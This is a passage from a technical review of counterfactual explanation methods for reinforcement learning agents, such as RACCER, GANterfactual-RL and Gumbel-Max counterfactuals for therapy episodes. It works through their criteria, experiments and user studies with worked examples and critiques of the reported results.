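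A later experiment tested the point that the chess position illustrates. In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) compared a search that counts actions with GANterfactual-RL, a generative method by Tobias Huber and colleagues that looks for similar states. On two small grids, the generated states had average proximity scores of 0.98 and 0.90, where 1 means identical. Their average reachability scores were 0.98 and 1.00, where 1 is the worst score and is given to any state that the program could not find within 20 actions. Almost all of the generated states were therefore very far away or out of reach. The comparison put GANterfactual-RL at a disadvantage, because Huber and colleagues designed it for images. About half of its states also failed to produce the desired action.

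The search that counted actions also found states slightly more similar in features, with proximity scores of 0.99 and 0.96. So the experiment shows that a state can be close in features and still out of reach, but it doesn't show that reachability requires giving up similarity. On a small grid, each step moves the agent one square, so states a few steps away usually look similar.

According to Gajcin and Dusparic, a counterfactual like the chess position is not useful to someone who cannot reach it. That is right if the person is a player who wants advice, but it seems too strong if they want to understand the move. Nobody can move the blue lock in the corridor, yet the state with the lock on square 3 is probably the most informative of the four, because it shows that the agent was heading for the lock.

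### Rules that change several features at once

Sparse explanations change only one or two features, but the actions available in an environment often can't change so few. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) uses a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme with five stations and 38 features, in which the agent moves bikes between stations to prevent shortages. A state with one extra bike at one station and no other change would be very sparse, but the bike has to come from somewhere, and customers keep renting and returning bikes in the meantime.

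Three searches that used the simulator's own actions changed between 31% and 59% of the features on average, or roughly 12 to 23 of the 38. A version of GANterfactual-RL, which does not have to follow the rules, changed 69%. Following the rules therefore did not make the explanations less sparse than those from GANterfactual-RL. A method that directly minimised the number of changed features would have been a tougher comparison.

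The same rules are also the main advantage of the sequential setting. A bank rarely has the equations needed to give causally consistent advice, but a simulator computes the side effects of each action. In the bike-sharing study, only 82% of the states from GANterfactual-RL satisfied three basic conditions, such as no station holding more bikes than its capacity. All states from the other three methods did, as expected, since those methods search only states the simulator produces.

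This advantage depends on having a suitable simulator. Gajcin and colleagues had to modify theirs so they could reset it to any intermediate state and try different actions from there. A hospital cannot do that with a patient. It could use a model fitted to past cases, but the counterfactuals would be only as accurate as that model.

### The agent's usual behaviour

When there is no training set, a program can let the agent act and record the states it visits. A plausible state is then one that the agent tends to visit. This conflicts with validity, because a counterfactual needs a state in which the agent acts differently, and there may be none on its usual path. In the corridor, the agent walks two squares to the right and opens the lock, so it never reaches any of the four states in the table. Counterfactuals that change the goal are even harder to find because, as Gajcin and Dusparic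 note, the records of an agent pursuing one goal are unlikely to include the same situation with another goal.

In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic add a criterion called fidelity, the probability that the agent itself would take the actions that lead to the counterfactual state. If the agent prefers the blue key, they argue, explaining its behaviour by what it would have done with the red one could be misleading. This criterion suits someone who wants to predict the agent, because situations that rarely arise tell them little. But someone who wants to know whether the key's colour matters needs a counterfactual that changes the key, even if its fidelity is low.

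The conflict came up often in the experiment. On one grid, where the agent has to shoot a dragon, the search found no counterfactual in 123 of 500 cases. In 80 of these, the user had asked about an action that a well-trained agent would never take. For example, it has no reason to step left if the dragon is in the rightmost column. On the other grid, such requests accounted for 72 of 77 failures. When the search did find a state, the agent's estimated probability of taking the actions that led there averaged only 21% on the first grid and 40% on the second.

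### Short routes and certain ones

Suppose two routes lead to a state in which the agent would pick the desired action. One takes three steps and crosses two icy squares, and the other takes seven steps on dry ground. If each icy square carries a 10% chance of an accident that ends the attempt, the icy route works with probability $0.9^2$, or 81%, while the dry one always works. The icy route is better for reachability because it is shorter. The dry route is better for stochastic certainty, which is the probability that the agent picks the desired action after the listed steps.

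The environment may also change along the way. If $q$ is the probability that nothing relevant changes during a step, the icy route works with probability $0.81q^3$ and the dry one with probability $q^7$. The dry route is more likely to work only if $q^4 > 0.81$, that is, if the chance of a change is below about 5% per step. Above that, the icy route is both shorter and more likely to work, so the two criteria no longer conflict.

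In *ACTER*, which changes past actions instead of states, Gajcin and Dusparic say that some of their criteria contradict each other. One user may want to be as sure as possible of avoiding a failure, while another would accept more risk to change fewer actions. In their driving experiment, the method that avoided crashes most reliably also changed more actions on average. The comparison is rough because the other methods could change only one action and each method succeeded on a different set of crashes.

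### Looking back and looking forward

A refused loan applicant might learn that she would have got the loan if her income had been higher, or that she will get it if her income rises. Psychologists call the first statement counterfactual and the second prefactual. Gajcin and Dusparic report that psychologists have found the two involve different mental processes. For a single prediction, both statements come from the same calculation, because the model doesn't represent time. The calculations differ for an agent, where a counterfactual can identify the earlier mistake that led to a bad result and a prefactual can identify a way out of a bad state.

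*Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic, 2024) defines the two directions for "even if" statements, which describe changes that would have left the outcome the same. The distinction works equally well for counterfactuals. Let $s_n$ be the present state. A backward search returns to an earlier state $s_{n-k}$, changes what happened from there, and ends with a different present, $s'_n$. A forward search starts from $s_n$ and ends with a possible future state, $s'_{n+k}$.

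In their example, a farmer wonders why the fruit is not heavier. The backward explanation is that more rain would have made no difference, and the forward explanation is that more watering will make no difference. The two also differ in that the farmer controls the watering but not the rain. That difference is separate from whether an explanation looks backward or forward, since a backward explanation could also be about watering.

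Chance matters differently when we look back than when we look forward. Suppose the agent took the dry route, and we can tell from the simulator's random numbers that it would have had no accident on the ice. Looking back, we can say the icy route would have worked, but looking forward from the same starting point, we can only say it has an 81% chance of working. Outside a simulator, nobody can check what would have happened on the route the agent didn't take.

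Counterfactuals usually concern only the past. In *Counterfactuals for the Future*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2022) attribute this restriction to an assumption about the random factors behind an outcome. They consider cases in which these factors are stable for a given individual, so that a counterfactual about the past can help predict the future. For example, if the ice on a certain square is thick and stays thick, knowing that it would have held yesterday is a reason to cross it today.

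Looking back also requires a decision about how the change came about. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) points out that in a deterministic world, something could have been different only if either the laws of nature or the background conditions had been different. Replacing the blue key with the red one on square 4 breaks the rules of the corridor, where keys do not change colour. To keep the rules, we have to change the past so that the agent fetched the red key first. It would then have reached square 4 later, and in a larger environment much else might have changed by then.

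Three of the searches in the bike-sharing study used the simulator, two looking forward and one looking back. One forward search took about 191 seconds per explanation and changed 31% of the features, and the other took about 35 seconds and changed 57%. The backward search used the same algorithm as the faster forward one, but took about 71 seconds and changed 59%. Gajcin and colleagues did not test which kind of explanation was more useful to people, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

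## How is a counterfactual state found for an agent's action?

Suppose an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$, and someone asks why it did not take action $a'$. One answer is a counterfactual state $s'$, in which the agent would take $a'$. The first methods looked for such a state close to $s$, and researchers tested them on Atari games, where the agent sees only the screen. Adjusting single pixels works badly on such images. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tried an existing method that treats each pixel as a feature. The resulting pictures were either unchanged or full of "snow", so they searched a compressed version of the game instead.

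### Searching a latent space

The last layer of the agent's network takes a list of 256 numbers, $z$, which sums up what the earlier layers extracted from the screen, and turns it into a probability for each action. Researchers call such a list a latent representation, and the space of all possible lists a latent space. Olson and colleagues record 25 million steps of play and use them to train several more networks:

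- An encoder reduces a frame of the game to 16 numbers, and a generator rebuilds the frame from these numbers and the agent's action probabilities.
- A discriminator tries to work out the action probabilities from the 16 numbers alone, while the encoder learns to prevent this. The 16 numbers then mostly describe what is irrelevant to the agent's choice, and the generator has to get the rest from the probabilities.
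- A Wasserstein autoencoder translates $z$ into another list, $z_w$, and back. Many points in an ordinary latent space correspond to no realistic frame, and this network learns a space with fewer such holes.

To explain an action, the program translates the present frame into a point $z_w^0$ and follows the gradient to minimise

$$\|z_w - z_w^0\|_2^2 + \log\bigl(1 - \pi(z_w, a')\bigr),$$

where $\pi(z_w, a')$ is the probability of the desired action at $z_w$. The first term keeps the new point close to the old one, and the second falls as the desired action becomes more likely. The program then gives the new action probabilities and the original 16 numbers to the generator, which draws $s'$. In the game Q\*bert, a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its cubes. One counterfactual frame showed that the agent would have jumped up and to the left if it had already visited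 the cube on its upper right.

This procedure can fail to produce a valid counterfactual in two ways. First, the formula does not require $a'$ to become the most likely action. For example, in a one-dimensional latent space with two actions, the probability of $a'$ might be $1/(1+e^{-kz})$, so that the agent switches to $a'$ at $z = 0$. If $k = 1$, a search that starts at −0.5 stops at about −0.29, and the action stays the same. If $k = 4$, the search continues to about 1.5, although the nearest valid point is only 0.5 from the start. Second, the procedure does not check the finished frame. The search changes the action at a point in the latent space, but the agent may still choose a different action when given the generated frame.

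### Translating one kind of state into another

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, treat the task as image translation, like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. All the states in which the agent would go left form one set, all those in which it would go right form another, and so on. They use StarGAN, an existing network design for translating between several kinds of image. Its generator $G$ takes a frame and the desired action, and learns to minimise a weighted sum of three terms:

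- The adversarial loss is high if a second network can tell the generated frame from a real one.
- The classification loss is high if that second network does not place the frame among the states where the agent takes $a'$.
- The reconstruction loss, $\|s - G(G(s, a'), a)\|_1$, is high if translating the frame to $a'$ and back to $a$ does not restore the original. This discourages changes to details that have nothing to do with the action.

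The three terms correspond roughly to plausibility, validity and proximity. Training needs only a record of states and actions, so the method works without access to the agent's network. A trained agent tends to repeat the same few routes and to use some actions much more than others, so Huber and colleagues removed duplicates from the record and evened out the number of frames for each action. For one agent, validity was 59% with these steps and 45% without them.

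They compared the two methods on three agents that play Pacman and two that play Space Invaders:

| Agent | Validity, latent search | Validity, translation | Pixel values unchanged, latent search | Pixel values unchanged, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman, hunts blue ghosts | 28% | 59% | 33% | 73% |
| Pacman, collects power pills | 20% | 49% | 32% | 70% |
| Pacman, avoids ghosts | 20% | 46% | 32% | 45% |
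| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% | 89% | 97% |
| Space Invaders, cannot see its own ship | 17% | 53% | 94% | 96% |

The Pacman agents have five actions and the Space Invaders agents have six. If each action had equally many frames, a random frame would get the desired action 20% or 17% of the time, so most of the validity rates for the latent search are no better than chance. Translation does much better, but up to half of its explanations are still false. One likely reason is that the second network only estimates what the agent would do, and training never queries the agent itself. Another may be that these agents use the last four frames to detect motion. The method generates only one frame, which Huber and colleagues copied four times before giving it to the agent, so nothing on the screen appeared to move.

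### Searching the agent's possible actions

Neither method accounts for how the agent would get to the new state, and states that look alike can be many steps apart. RACCER, by Gajcin and Dusparic, searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one where the agent would choose $a'$. It therefore needs both the agent and a simulator of the environment.

The program builds a tree with the present state at its root. Each branch is an action, and each further node is a state that the action can lead to. It repeats these steps 300 times:

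1. Starting from the root, it follows the most promising branches until it reaches a state that it has not yet explored. At each node $n$ it picks the action $a$ with the highest
$$V(n,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(n)}{N(n,a)}},$$
where $V(n,a)$ is the average value of the states that $a$ has led to, $N(n)$ is the number of visits to the node and $N(n,a)$ is the number of times the program has tried $a$ there. The second part favours rarely tried actions, so that the search does not settle on the first good route.
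2. It tries every action from the unexplored state and adds the results to the tree. Because the environment is partly random, one action can lead to several states.
3. It scores the new states and updates the averages on the way back to the root.

At the end, it discards every state in which the agent would not choose $a'$ and returns the best of the rest. The score comes from a loss with three parts, all between 0 and 1, where lower is better:

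$$L = \alpha R + \beta F + \gamma S.$$

$R$ is the number of actions on the route, scaled to fit the range. $F = 1 - \prod_i p_i$ is one minus the probability that the agent would take all of those actions. $S$ is one minus the chance that the agent chooses $a'$ after the route. The program estimates this chance by simulating the route ten times.

In this example, the three weights are 1, the number of steps is divided by 10, and the agent would take each step with probability 0.8. One candidate state looks almost the same as the present one but is 9 steps away, and the desired action follows half of the time. Another looks less similar but is 2 steps away, and the desired action follows 90% of the time.

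| | Similar state | Less similar state |
|---|---|---|
| $R$ | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| $F$ | $1 - 0.8^9 = 0.87$ | $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ |
| $S$ | $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ | $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ |
| $L$ | 2.27 | 0.66 |

RACCER returns the second state. Similarity in features plays no part, because the loss contains no term for it.

The terms overlap, since $F$ also penalises length. A third step on the short route would add 0.1 to $R$ and 0.128 to $F$, although the agent would be just as likely to take it as either of the first two. $S$ often rises with length too, because a longer route leaves more time for the environment to change.

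The overlap can affect which state the program returns. Suppose a 6-step route always works and a 2-step route works 40% of the time. Their losses are 1.34 and 1.16, so the program picks the 2-step route. If $F$ used the geometric mean of the probabilities, $F$ would be 0.2 for both routes, the losses would be 0.8 and 1.0, and the program would pick the 6-step route. A developer who uses the loss unchanged should probably give $R$ a lower weight.

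The paper's formula for estimating $S$ appears to be missing a "one minus". It gives the share of simulated runs that ended with the desired action, so if it were taken literally, the program would choose the less reliable of two otherwise equal routes. The paper also lists all three weights as −1, apparently another slip. This may mean that the program maximises the negative of the loss, which is the same as minimising the loss with weights of 1.

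Gajcin and Dusparic describe the method as independent of the type of agent, but $F$ requires a probability for each action. They derive these probabilities from the agent's own estimates of how good each action is. Their experiments used a type of agent that normally takes the action with the highest estimate, so $F$ measures how strongly the agent favours a route, not how often it would take that route.

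### Two grid worlds

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL on two small grids, Stochastic GridWorld and Frozen Lake. In GridWorld, the agent has to line up with a dragon before it can shoot it. Trees and walls can block the shot, and trees can grow back after the agent chops them down. In Frozen Lake, the agent walks to a goal, but on icy squares it sometimes stays put when it tries to move. Gajcin and Dusparic explained the actions of a fully trained agent in each environment, and then those of one trained for a tenth of the time.

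| | GridWorld, GANterfactual-RL | GridWorld, RACCER | Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake, RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fully trained agent* | | | | |
| Found a counterfactual | 100% | 75% | 100% | 81% |
| Valid | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Possible under the rules | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Features changed | 19% | 11% | 61% | 14% |
| *Partly trained agent* | | | | |
| Found a counterfactual | 100% | 78% | 100% | 44% |
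| Valid | 55% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Possible under the rules | 47% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Features changed | 24% | 11% | 81% | 14% |

RACCER's perfect scores for validity and for keeping to the rules follow from its design. For the fully trained agents, its routes were about three actions long, if $R$ was scaled by the limit of 20 actions. The desired action followed in 82% of simulated runs in GridWorld and 92% in Frozen Lake. These averages cover only the cases in which RACCER found a counterfactual state.

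Apart from requests for actions that a fully trained agent would never take, RACCER missed a counterfactual in only 43 of 500 cases in GridWorld and 5 of 400 in Frozen Lake. (The paper gives the second figure as 0.0125%, but it is 1.25%.)

Gajcin and Dusparic expected translation to work less well for a partly trained agent, because its choices are more erratic and the sets of states are harder to tell apart. The results agree. Gajcin and Dusparic also write that RACCER performed comparably for both kinds of agent. The states it found were of comparable quality, but in Frozen Lake it found one for only 44% of the requests about the partly trained agent, compared with 81% for the fully trained one. Developers are most likely to need explanations for agents that, like the partly trained one, don't yet work properly.

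### What people learned from the explanations

Olson and colleagues first tested whether their counterfactual frames looked real. Thirty people rated images from Space Invaders from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). The average was 4.97 for real frames, 4.00 for counterfactual frames and 1.93 for frames from a simplified version of the method. The difference between real and counterfactual frames was not statistically significant, but with a gap of almost one point, this is little evidence that people could not tell them apart.

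In a second study, 60 non-experts in machine learning had to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty. The agents played about equally well, but one could not see its own ship. The participants watched a video of each agent, then said which was faulty and what it could not see. They next went through 20 explanations, saw a chart summarising their answers, and answered the same two questions again. Half the participants saw frames from the generator. The others saw the closest real frame, by distance in the agent's latent space, in which the agent had acted differently.

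| | Generated frames | Real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the faulty agent from the videos | 57% | 63% |
| Identified it after the explanations | 90% | 47% |
| Also identified what it could not see, from the videos | 0% | 0% |
| Also identified this after the explanations | 60% | 17% |

Random guessing would answer both questions correctly 12.5% of the time. One passage of the paper claims that the real frames also significantly helped people find the faulty agent, but the paper's counts show that fewer people found it, though the fall was not significant. Even the closest of 25 million real frames could be very different, for example because many enemies had disappeared or the game had restarted. Closeness therefore seems to have mattered more here than realism, as it did in the alien game. However, the two groups also saw different alternative actions, which could also have affected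 the results.

The generated frames helped participants considerably, even though Huber and colleagues found that only 17–18% of such frames were valid for the same two agents. Participants probably learned from what stayed the same. The ship never moved in the faulty agent's counterfactual frames, which showed that the ship's position had no influence on the agent. A set of explanations can reveal this kind of fault even if most of them are invalid. The result is less relevant to someone who wants to know why an agent took one particular action.

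Huber and colleagues set a harder task. Their three Pacman agents pursued different aims because each had trained with different rewards, and none had a defect. Participants saw five typical situations for each agent and chose up to two objects that mattered most to it. One group saw no explanations, and the others saw one counterfactual for each situation. Participants averaged 0.8 out of 3 without explanations, 1.18 with frames from the latent search and 1.65 with translated frames. The translated frames' advantage over both alternatives was statistically significant.

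Part of this advantage may come from how participants were selected. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people for each group and excluded, among others, those who never looked at the counterfactuals. This rule could not apply to the group without explanations, which kept all 30 people, while the translation group fell to 23. Those who remained in the translation group may have been more careful on average.

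The participants also chose which of two agents should play for them, once to score as many points as possible and once to survive as long as possible. Counterfactuals did not help them choose or make them more satisfied. Those who saw no explanations gave higher satisfaction ratings than those who saw frames from the latent search. Ratings for the translated frames were probably lower too, since a one-sided test for higher satisfaction, which the researchers had predicted, gave a $p$-value of 0.996. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the generated frames.

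The study of RACCER had 121 participants after attention checks. For each of two GridWorld agents, they saw ten situations with two counterfactuals each, then predicted what the agent would do in ten new situations. The group given RACCER's explanations got 76% right, compared with 71% for the group given GANterfactual-RL's. The difference is statistically significant but is only about one more correct answer in 20. The study had no group without explanations, so it does not show how much either kind helped.

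One of the two agents went around walls to save costs, and the other chopped through them to save time. Participants were asked which agent they would choose to keep costs low or to finish quickly. Those in the RACCER group chose correctly 53% of the time and the other participants 59%. The difference was not significant, and guessing would give 50%. Huber and colleagues partly attributed a similar result in their study to people's limited knowledge of Pacman, where an agent that takes risks to catch blue ghosts can score more than one that survives longer. That cannot be the whole explanation, since GridWorld has simple rules and participants were asked about the two agents' priorities almost directly. Explanations of single actions may be a poor way to learn an agent's overall priorities.

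Participants found RACCER's explanations more useful, detailed and complete than the others. They did not find them significantly more trustworthy, reliable or actionable, although RACCER is designed to find states that one can reach.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) adds a reverse world model to the agent, a network that generates states that could have come before the present one. When the agent does something unexpected, the program shows the user an earlier state in which the agent would have taken the action the user expected. In a user study, these explanations significantly improved people's ability to identify what in the environment had caused a failure. They also increased satisfaction and trust and reduced mental effort.

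### A larger system

Gajcin and colleagues' 2026 study of the simulated bike-sharing scheme is the most demanding comparison of these methods so far. It introduces EARL, a software library that includes GANterfactual-RL, which the researchers adapted to non-image states, and three versions of RACCER. One version uses the tree search, and the other two, RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind, replace it with an evolutionary search that treats $R$, $F$ and $S$ as separate objectives, much as MOC does for single predictions. RACCER-Advance varies the agent's future actions, while RACCER-Rewind varies its recent ones.

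An action in this scheme consists of a station to take bikes from, a station to bring them to, and a number of bikes. Gajcin and colleagues ran all four methods on 100 states in which the choice of action mattered a lot, and each method found a counterfactual for 99% of them. This result is better than RACCER's on the grids, but the task was easier because any change of action counted. For example, a state in which the agent would move seven bikes instead of six would qualify, though few users would ask about that change.

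The methods differ most in when they need computing time. GANterfactual-RL took 50,000 seconds (about 14 hours) to train, and then produced each explanation in under a millisecond. RACCER needed no training, but each explanation took over three minutes with its slowest version, the tree search, and about 35 seconds with its fastest, Advance. At these speeds, GANterfactual-RL takes less total time than the tree search after about 260 explanations, and less than Advance after about 1,400. Even 35 seconds would be slow for an operator who wants to question a surprising decision immediately. But a developer who uses GANterfactual-RL has to filter out the impossible states it produces and retrain it for each new policy.

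All four methods had an average proximity between 0.55 and 0.57. The tree search was slightly ahead on this measure according to the paper's text, but last according to its table of results.

### Several counterfactuals and whole policies

In the bike-sharing study, each method returned only one counterfactual per state. An evolutionary search could return every undominated state it finds, as MOC does. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis that tests RACCER and a related method for "even if" statements in five environments, reports more diverse explanations than earlier methods produced. A simpler way to get variety is to ask about several actions. Participants in the RACCER study, for example, saw one state in which the agent would have chopped and one in which it would have shot. Gajcin and Dusparic designed ACTER to return a varied set, but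 it changes the agent's past actions instead of the state. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also bases its explanations on alternative sequences of actions.

Other methods explain a whole policy by comparing it with a slightly different one. *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL* (2023) asks what is the smallest change to a policy $\pi_0$ that would give it a certain average return, $R_{\text{target}}$. The method, COUNTERPOL, adjusts the policy $\pi$ to minimise

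$$\bigl|J_\pi - R_{\text{target}}\bigr| + k\, D(\pi, \pi_0),$$

where $J_\pi$ is the average return of the new policy and $D$ measures how much its action probabilities differ from the old ones. This is the 2017 objective with a policy in place of a loan application. Take the agent that can cross the ice, which works 81% of the time, or go round on dry ground, which always works. If it crosses the ice in 90% of its attempts, it succeeds 83% of the time overall. To succeed 90% of the time, it would have to cross the ice in only 53% of its attempts.

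Rachum and colleagues replace the return with a measure of some recurring behaviour. In their example, a car's score for collisions would fall from 0.7 to 0.1 if it slowed down more often and sped up less often when another vehicle was close ahead. They note that several policies may be equally close to the original and that the search may return a different one depending on where it starts. The Rashomon effect therefore applies to policies too. A user also has to find where the two policies differ, which is easy for one decision about ice but can be hard for a neural network that covers millions of states.

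In *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes*, Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues (2025) also look for small changes to a whole strategy. According to *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025), the changed strategy must reach desirable states with high probability.

*D'BEAST* (2026) removes bad experiences, such as leaving the road, or only the penalties for them, from a driving agent's training record and replays the rest to get a new policy. If the new policy drives differently, those experiences influenced the original one. If the new policy fails where the original agent succeeded, the program goes back to one of the last decisions before the failure where the two would have acted differently, and looks for a small group of bad experiences that accounts for the original agent's choice. The user might learn that the agent avoided accelerating straight ahead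 because it had left the road that way in training episode 435. A developer could look up that episode and judge whether it was a good reason.

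## How can a whole course of action be given a counterfactual?

The explanations so far mostly concern single decisions, but people also want to learn from a whole episode. A therapist whose patient is still depressed after twenty sessions may ask which sessions should have gone differently. In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) start with a record of past states and actions. They look for a sequence of actions that changes at most $k$ of those taken and would have led to a better outcome, measured by the sum of the rewards.

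A counterfactual for a course of therapy describes what would have happened to a particular patient under different treatment decisions, given how she actually responded. Nobody can rerun her therapy to observe this, and the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process describe only what usually happens to patients in her state. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore add a structural causal model, which requires an assumption that no data can confirm.

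### One patient, two treatments

Suppose treatment $a$ works for 40% of patients and treatment $b$ for 70%. A patient received $a$, and it failed. Would $b$ have worked?

Under the causal model that Tsirtsis and colleagues use, the probability is 50%. When there are only two possible results, their model is equivalent to giving each patient one hidden number between 0 and 1, which we can think of as how hard she is to treat. Treatment $a$ works if the number is below 0.4, and $b$ works if it is below 0.7. Since $a$ failed, her number must be between 0.4 and 1. Treatment $b$ would have worked if it is between 0.4 and 0.7, so the probability is

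$$\frac{0.7 - 0.4}{1 - 0.4} = 0.5.$$

If each treatment instead has its own hidden number and the two numbers are independent, the failure of $a$ gives no information about $b$, and the probability is 70%. It could even be 100% if the disease has two variants, where $a$ works only against the first and $b$ works for everyone with the second and for a quarter of those with the first.

All three accounts fit the same data. A randomised trial with a million patients would still reveal only the 40% and the 70%, because nobody can see how the same patient would have responded to the other treatment. At least 30% of all patients must respond to $b$ but not to $a$, and $a$ fails for 60%, so the chance that $b$ would have worked for a patient for whom $a$ failed lies between 50% and 100%. The model that Tsirtsis and colleagues chose gives the lowest possible value here. If side effects made $b$ worth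 trying only when its chance of success was above 60%, the switch would be worthwhile under the model with independent noise but not under theirs.

### The Gumbel-Max model

With more than two possible results, one hidden number is no longer enough. The Gumbel-Max model gives every possible next state $s$ its own noise value $U_{t,s}$ and picks the state with the highest score:

$$S_{t+1} = \arg\max_{s}\bigl\{\log P(s \mid S_t, A_t) + U_{t,s}\bigr\}.$$

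The noise values come from the Gumbel distribution, so the formula selects each state with exactly the probability $P(s \mid S_t, A_t)$ and reproduces the ordinary Markov decision process. The formula also determines what would have happened after another action, since we can keep the noise and change only the probabilities.

The calculation follows the standard steps of abduction, action and prediction. Tsirtsis and colleagues draw 1,000 sets of noise values that would each have produced the state that actually came next. They then replace the action and find which state each set produces. A state's counterfactual transition probability, $P_{\tau,t}$, is the share of sets that produce it, where $\tau$ is the observed episode. For the patient above, $b$ would work in about 500 of the 1,000 sets.

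Michael Oberst and David Sontag had already used this model for Markov decision processes, and its main attraction is a property called counterfactual stability. Under this property, a new action can replace the observed next state with another only if it multiplies the other state's probability by a larger factor than the observed state's. For example, if $a$ had worked for the patient, $b$ would certainly have worked too, since it makes success more likely and failure less likely. This is plausible for two doses of the same drug, but wrong if the two treatments suit different people. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) report in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* that Haugh and Singal have argued that stability needs to be justified by knowledge of the application. Haugh and Singal also found cases where stability allows counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

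### Choosing which actions to change

Once the counterfactual probabilities are known, the best changes can be found by dynamic programming, which solves the last step of the episode first and works backwards. Let $h(s, r, c)$ be the highest average reward that one could have collected over the last $r$ steps, starting from state $s$ with at most $c$ changes left. If $a_t$ is the action that was really taken at that point, then

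$$h(s,r,c) = \max\Bigl\{ R(s,a_t) + \sum_{s'} P_{\tau,t}(s' \mid s,a_t)\,h(s',r-1,c),\;\; \max_{a \neq a_t}\Bigl[R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_{\tau,t}(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c-1)\Bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The first option keeps the observed action and uses none of the $c$ changes. The second switches to the best alternative action and uses one change. When $c$ is zero, only the first option is possible.

Suppose the patient receives $a$ in each of three weeks, it fails every time, and she is still ill in week 4. Patients who recover stay well, and the outcome is the number of weeks she is well. Switching to $b$ in week 1 has a 50% chance of giving her three good weeks, or 1.5 on average. Switching in week 2 gives 1 on average, and switching in week 3 gives 0.5. With one change allowed, the explanation is therefore that the doctor should have used $b$ in the first week. With two, the doctor would switch in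 week 1 and, if that failed, use $b$ again in week 2, for an average of

$$0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times (0.5 \times 2) = 2.$$

A third change raises this only to 2.125.

The second change depends on whether the first one works, so the program returns a policy for changing the episode. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that this policy has the best possible average outcome under the causal model. They simulate it to get individual explanations. In this example, with two changes allowed, half of the simulated explanations change one treatment and half change two.

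The running time grows in proportion to $n^2mTk$, where $n$ is the number of states, $m$ the number of actions, $T$ the number of steps and $k$ the maximum number of changes. For 5 states, 11 actions, 20 steps and up to 3 changes, this product is 16,500. Checking every sequence with up to three changes would mean working out the possible results of about 1.16 million sequences.

### Therapy for depression

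Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to the records of 73 patients from a clinical trial of treatments for mild to moderate depression. Each patient had between 10 and 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. The state was the severity of the patient's symptoms on a standard questionnaire, in five levels from none to severe. The action was the theme the therapist chose for the session, and the researchers grouped these themes into eleven kinds. Each session earned a reward of 1 to 5 points, with more points for lower severity.

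They estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often each severity level followed each combination of level and theme, with a small adjustment that favoured moves to neighbouring levels. The search could not recommend a theme at a severity level where no therapist had tried it.

For most patients the best changes would have made little difference. The average outcome improved by more than 3% for only a fifth of them when up to three sessions could change. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that most therapists' choices were almost optimal in retrospect. That conclusion depends on several features of the set-up:

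- The 73 patients provide at most about 25 transitions, on average, for each of the 55 combinations of severity and theme, so the estimates are rough.
- The model assumes that no hidden factor affects both the choice of theme and the patient's progress. A therapist who saves a demanding theme for patients who seem ready for it would violate this assumption.
- The causal model may itself keep the gains small. In the two-treatment example it gave the most pessimistic answer that the data allowed.

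Up to three changes would have improved one patient's average outcome by 9.5%. The simulated explanations mostly changed the same few sessions, starting when the patient's symptoms began to worsen after an early recovery. They consistently replaced work on changing patterns of thought with behavioural activation, which focuses on daily structure and pleasant activities. A clinical researcher who had worked on the trial told Tsirtsis and colleagues that this was sensible, because changing thought patterns is very hard while symptoms are severe. This is encouraging, but it is one expert's opinion of one case. The therapists did not see the explanations, and Tsirtsis and colleagues name a user study as a next step.

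They also tested the method on artificial processes with 20 states and 10 actions. When the process was less predictable, the relative improvement was larger and the number of different explanations grew faster with $k$. They suggest keeping $k$ small when the environment is uncertain, because a person would have trouble reading dozens of alternative histories. In the therapy data, the method produced fewer than ten explanations per patient on average for up to four changes.

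### Sparsity, gain and drift

Most of the criteria for single predictions have a counterpart here. The limit $k$ is a sparsity requirement, and a better outcome replaces validity. This method maximises the outcome for a fixed amount of change, whereas the 2017 objective minimises the change needed to reach a fixed outcome. The choice of $k$ therefore determines the trade-off between the amount of change and the outcome. In the three-week example, the first change adds 1.5 good weeks, the second 0.5 and the third 0.125, so a doctor would probably learn most from the first.

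A small $k$ does not guarantee that the counterfactual episode stays close to the real one. Hong and Wang (2024) object in *Personalized Path Recourse* that the number of changed actions does not measure how far the paths diverge. If a taxi turns one street earlier and then makes the same moves as before, only one action has changed, but the taxi drives along different streets for the rest of the journey.

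Divergence also weakens the evidence. The inferred noise makes the explanation specific to this patient, but it is informative only about states that she could have reached in reality. Suppose that severity can change by at most one level per week and that the real patient was at level 4, the most severe. Her next level could only have been 3 or 4. If earlier changes have brought the counterfactual patient down to level 1, her next level can be 0, 1 or 2. What really happened that week provides no information about the noise for these levels, so the model uses the ordinary probabilities for any patient at level 1. In research on Markov decision processes, the dependence of the counterfactual on what really happened is called counterfactual influence. In the therapy model, larger jumps had small but nonzero probabilities, so this influence would weaken but not disappear.

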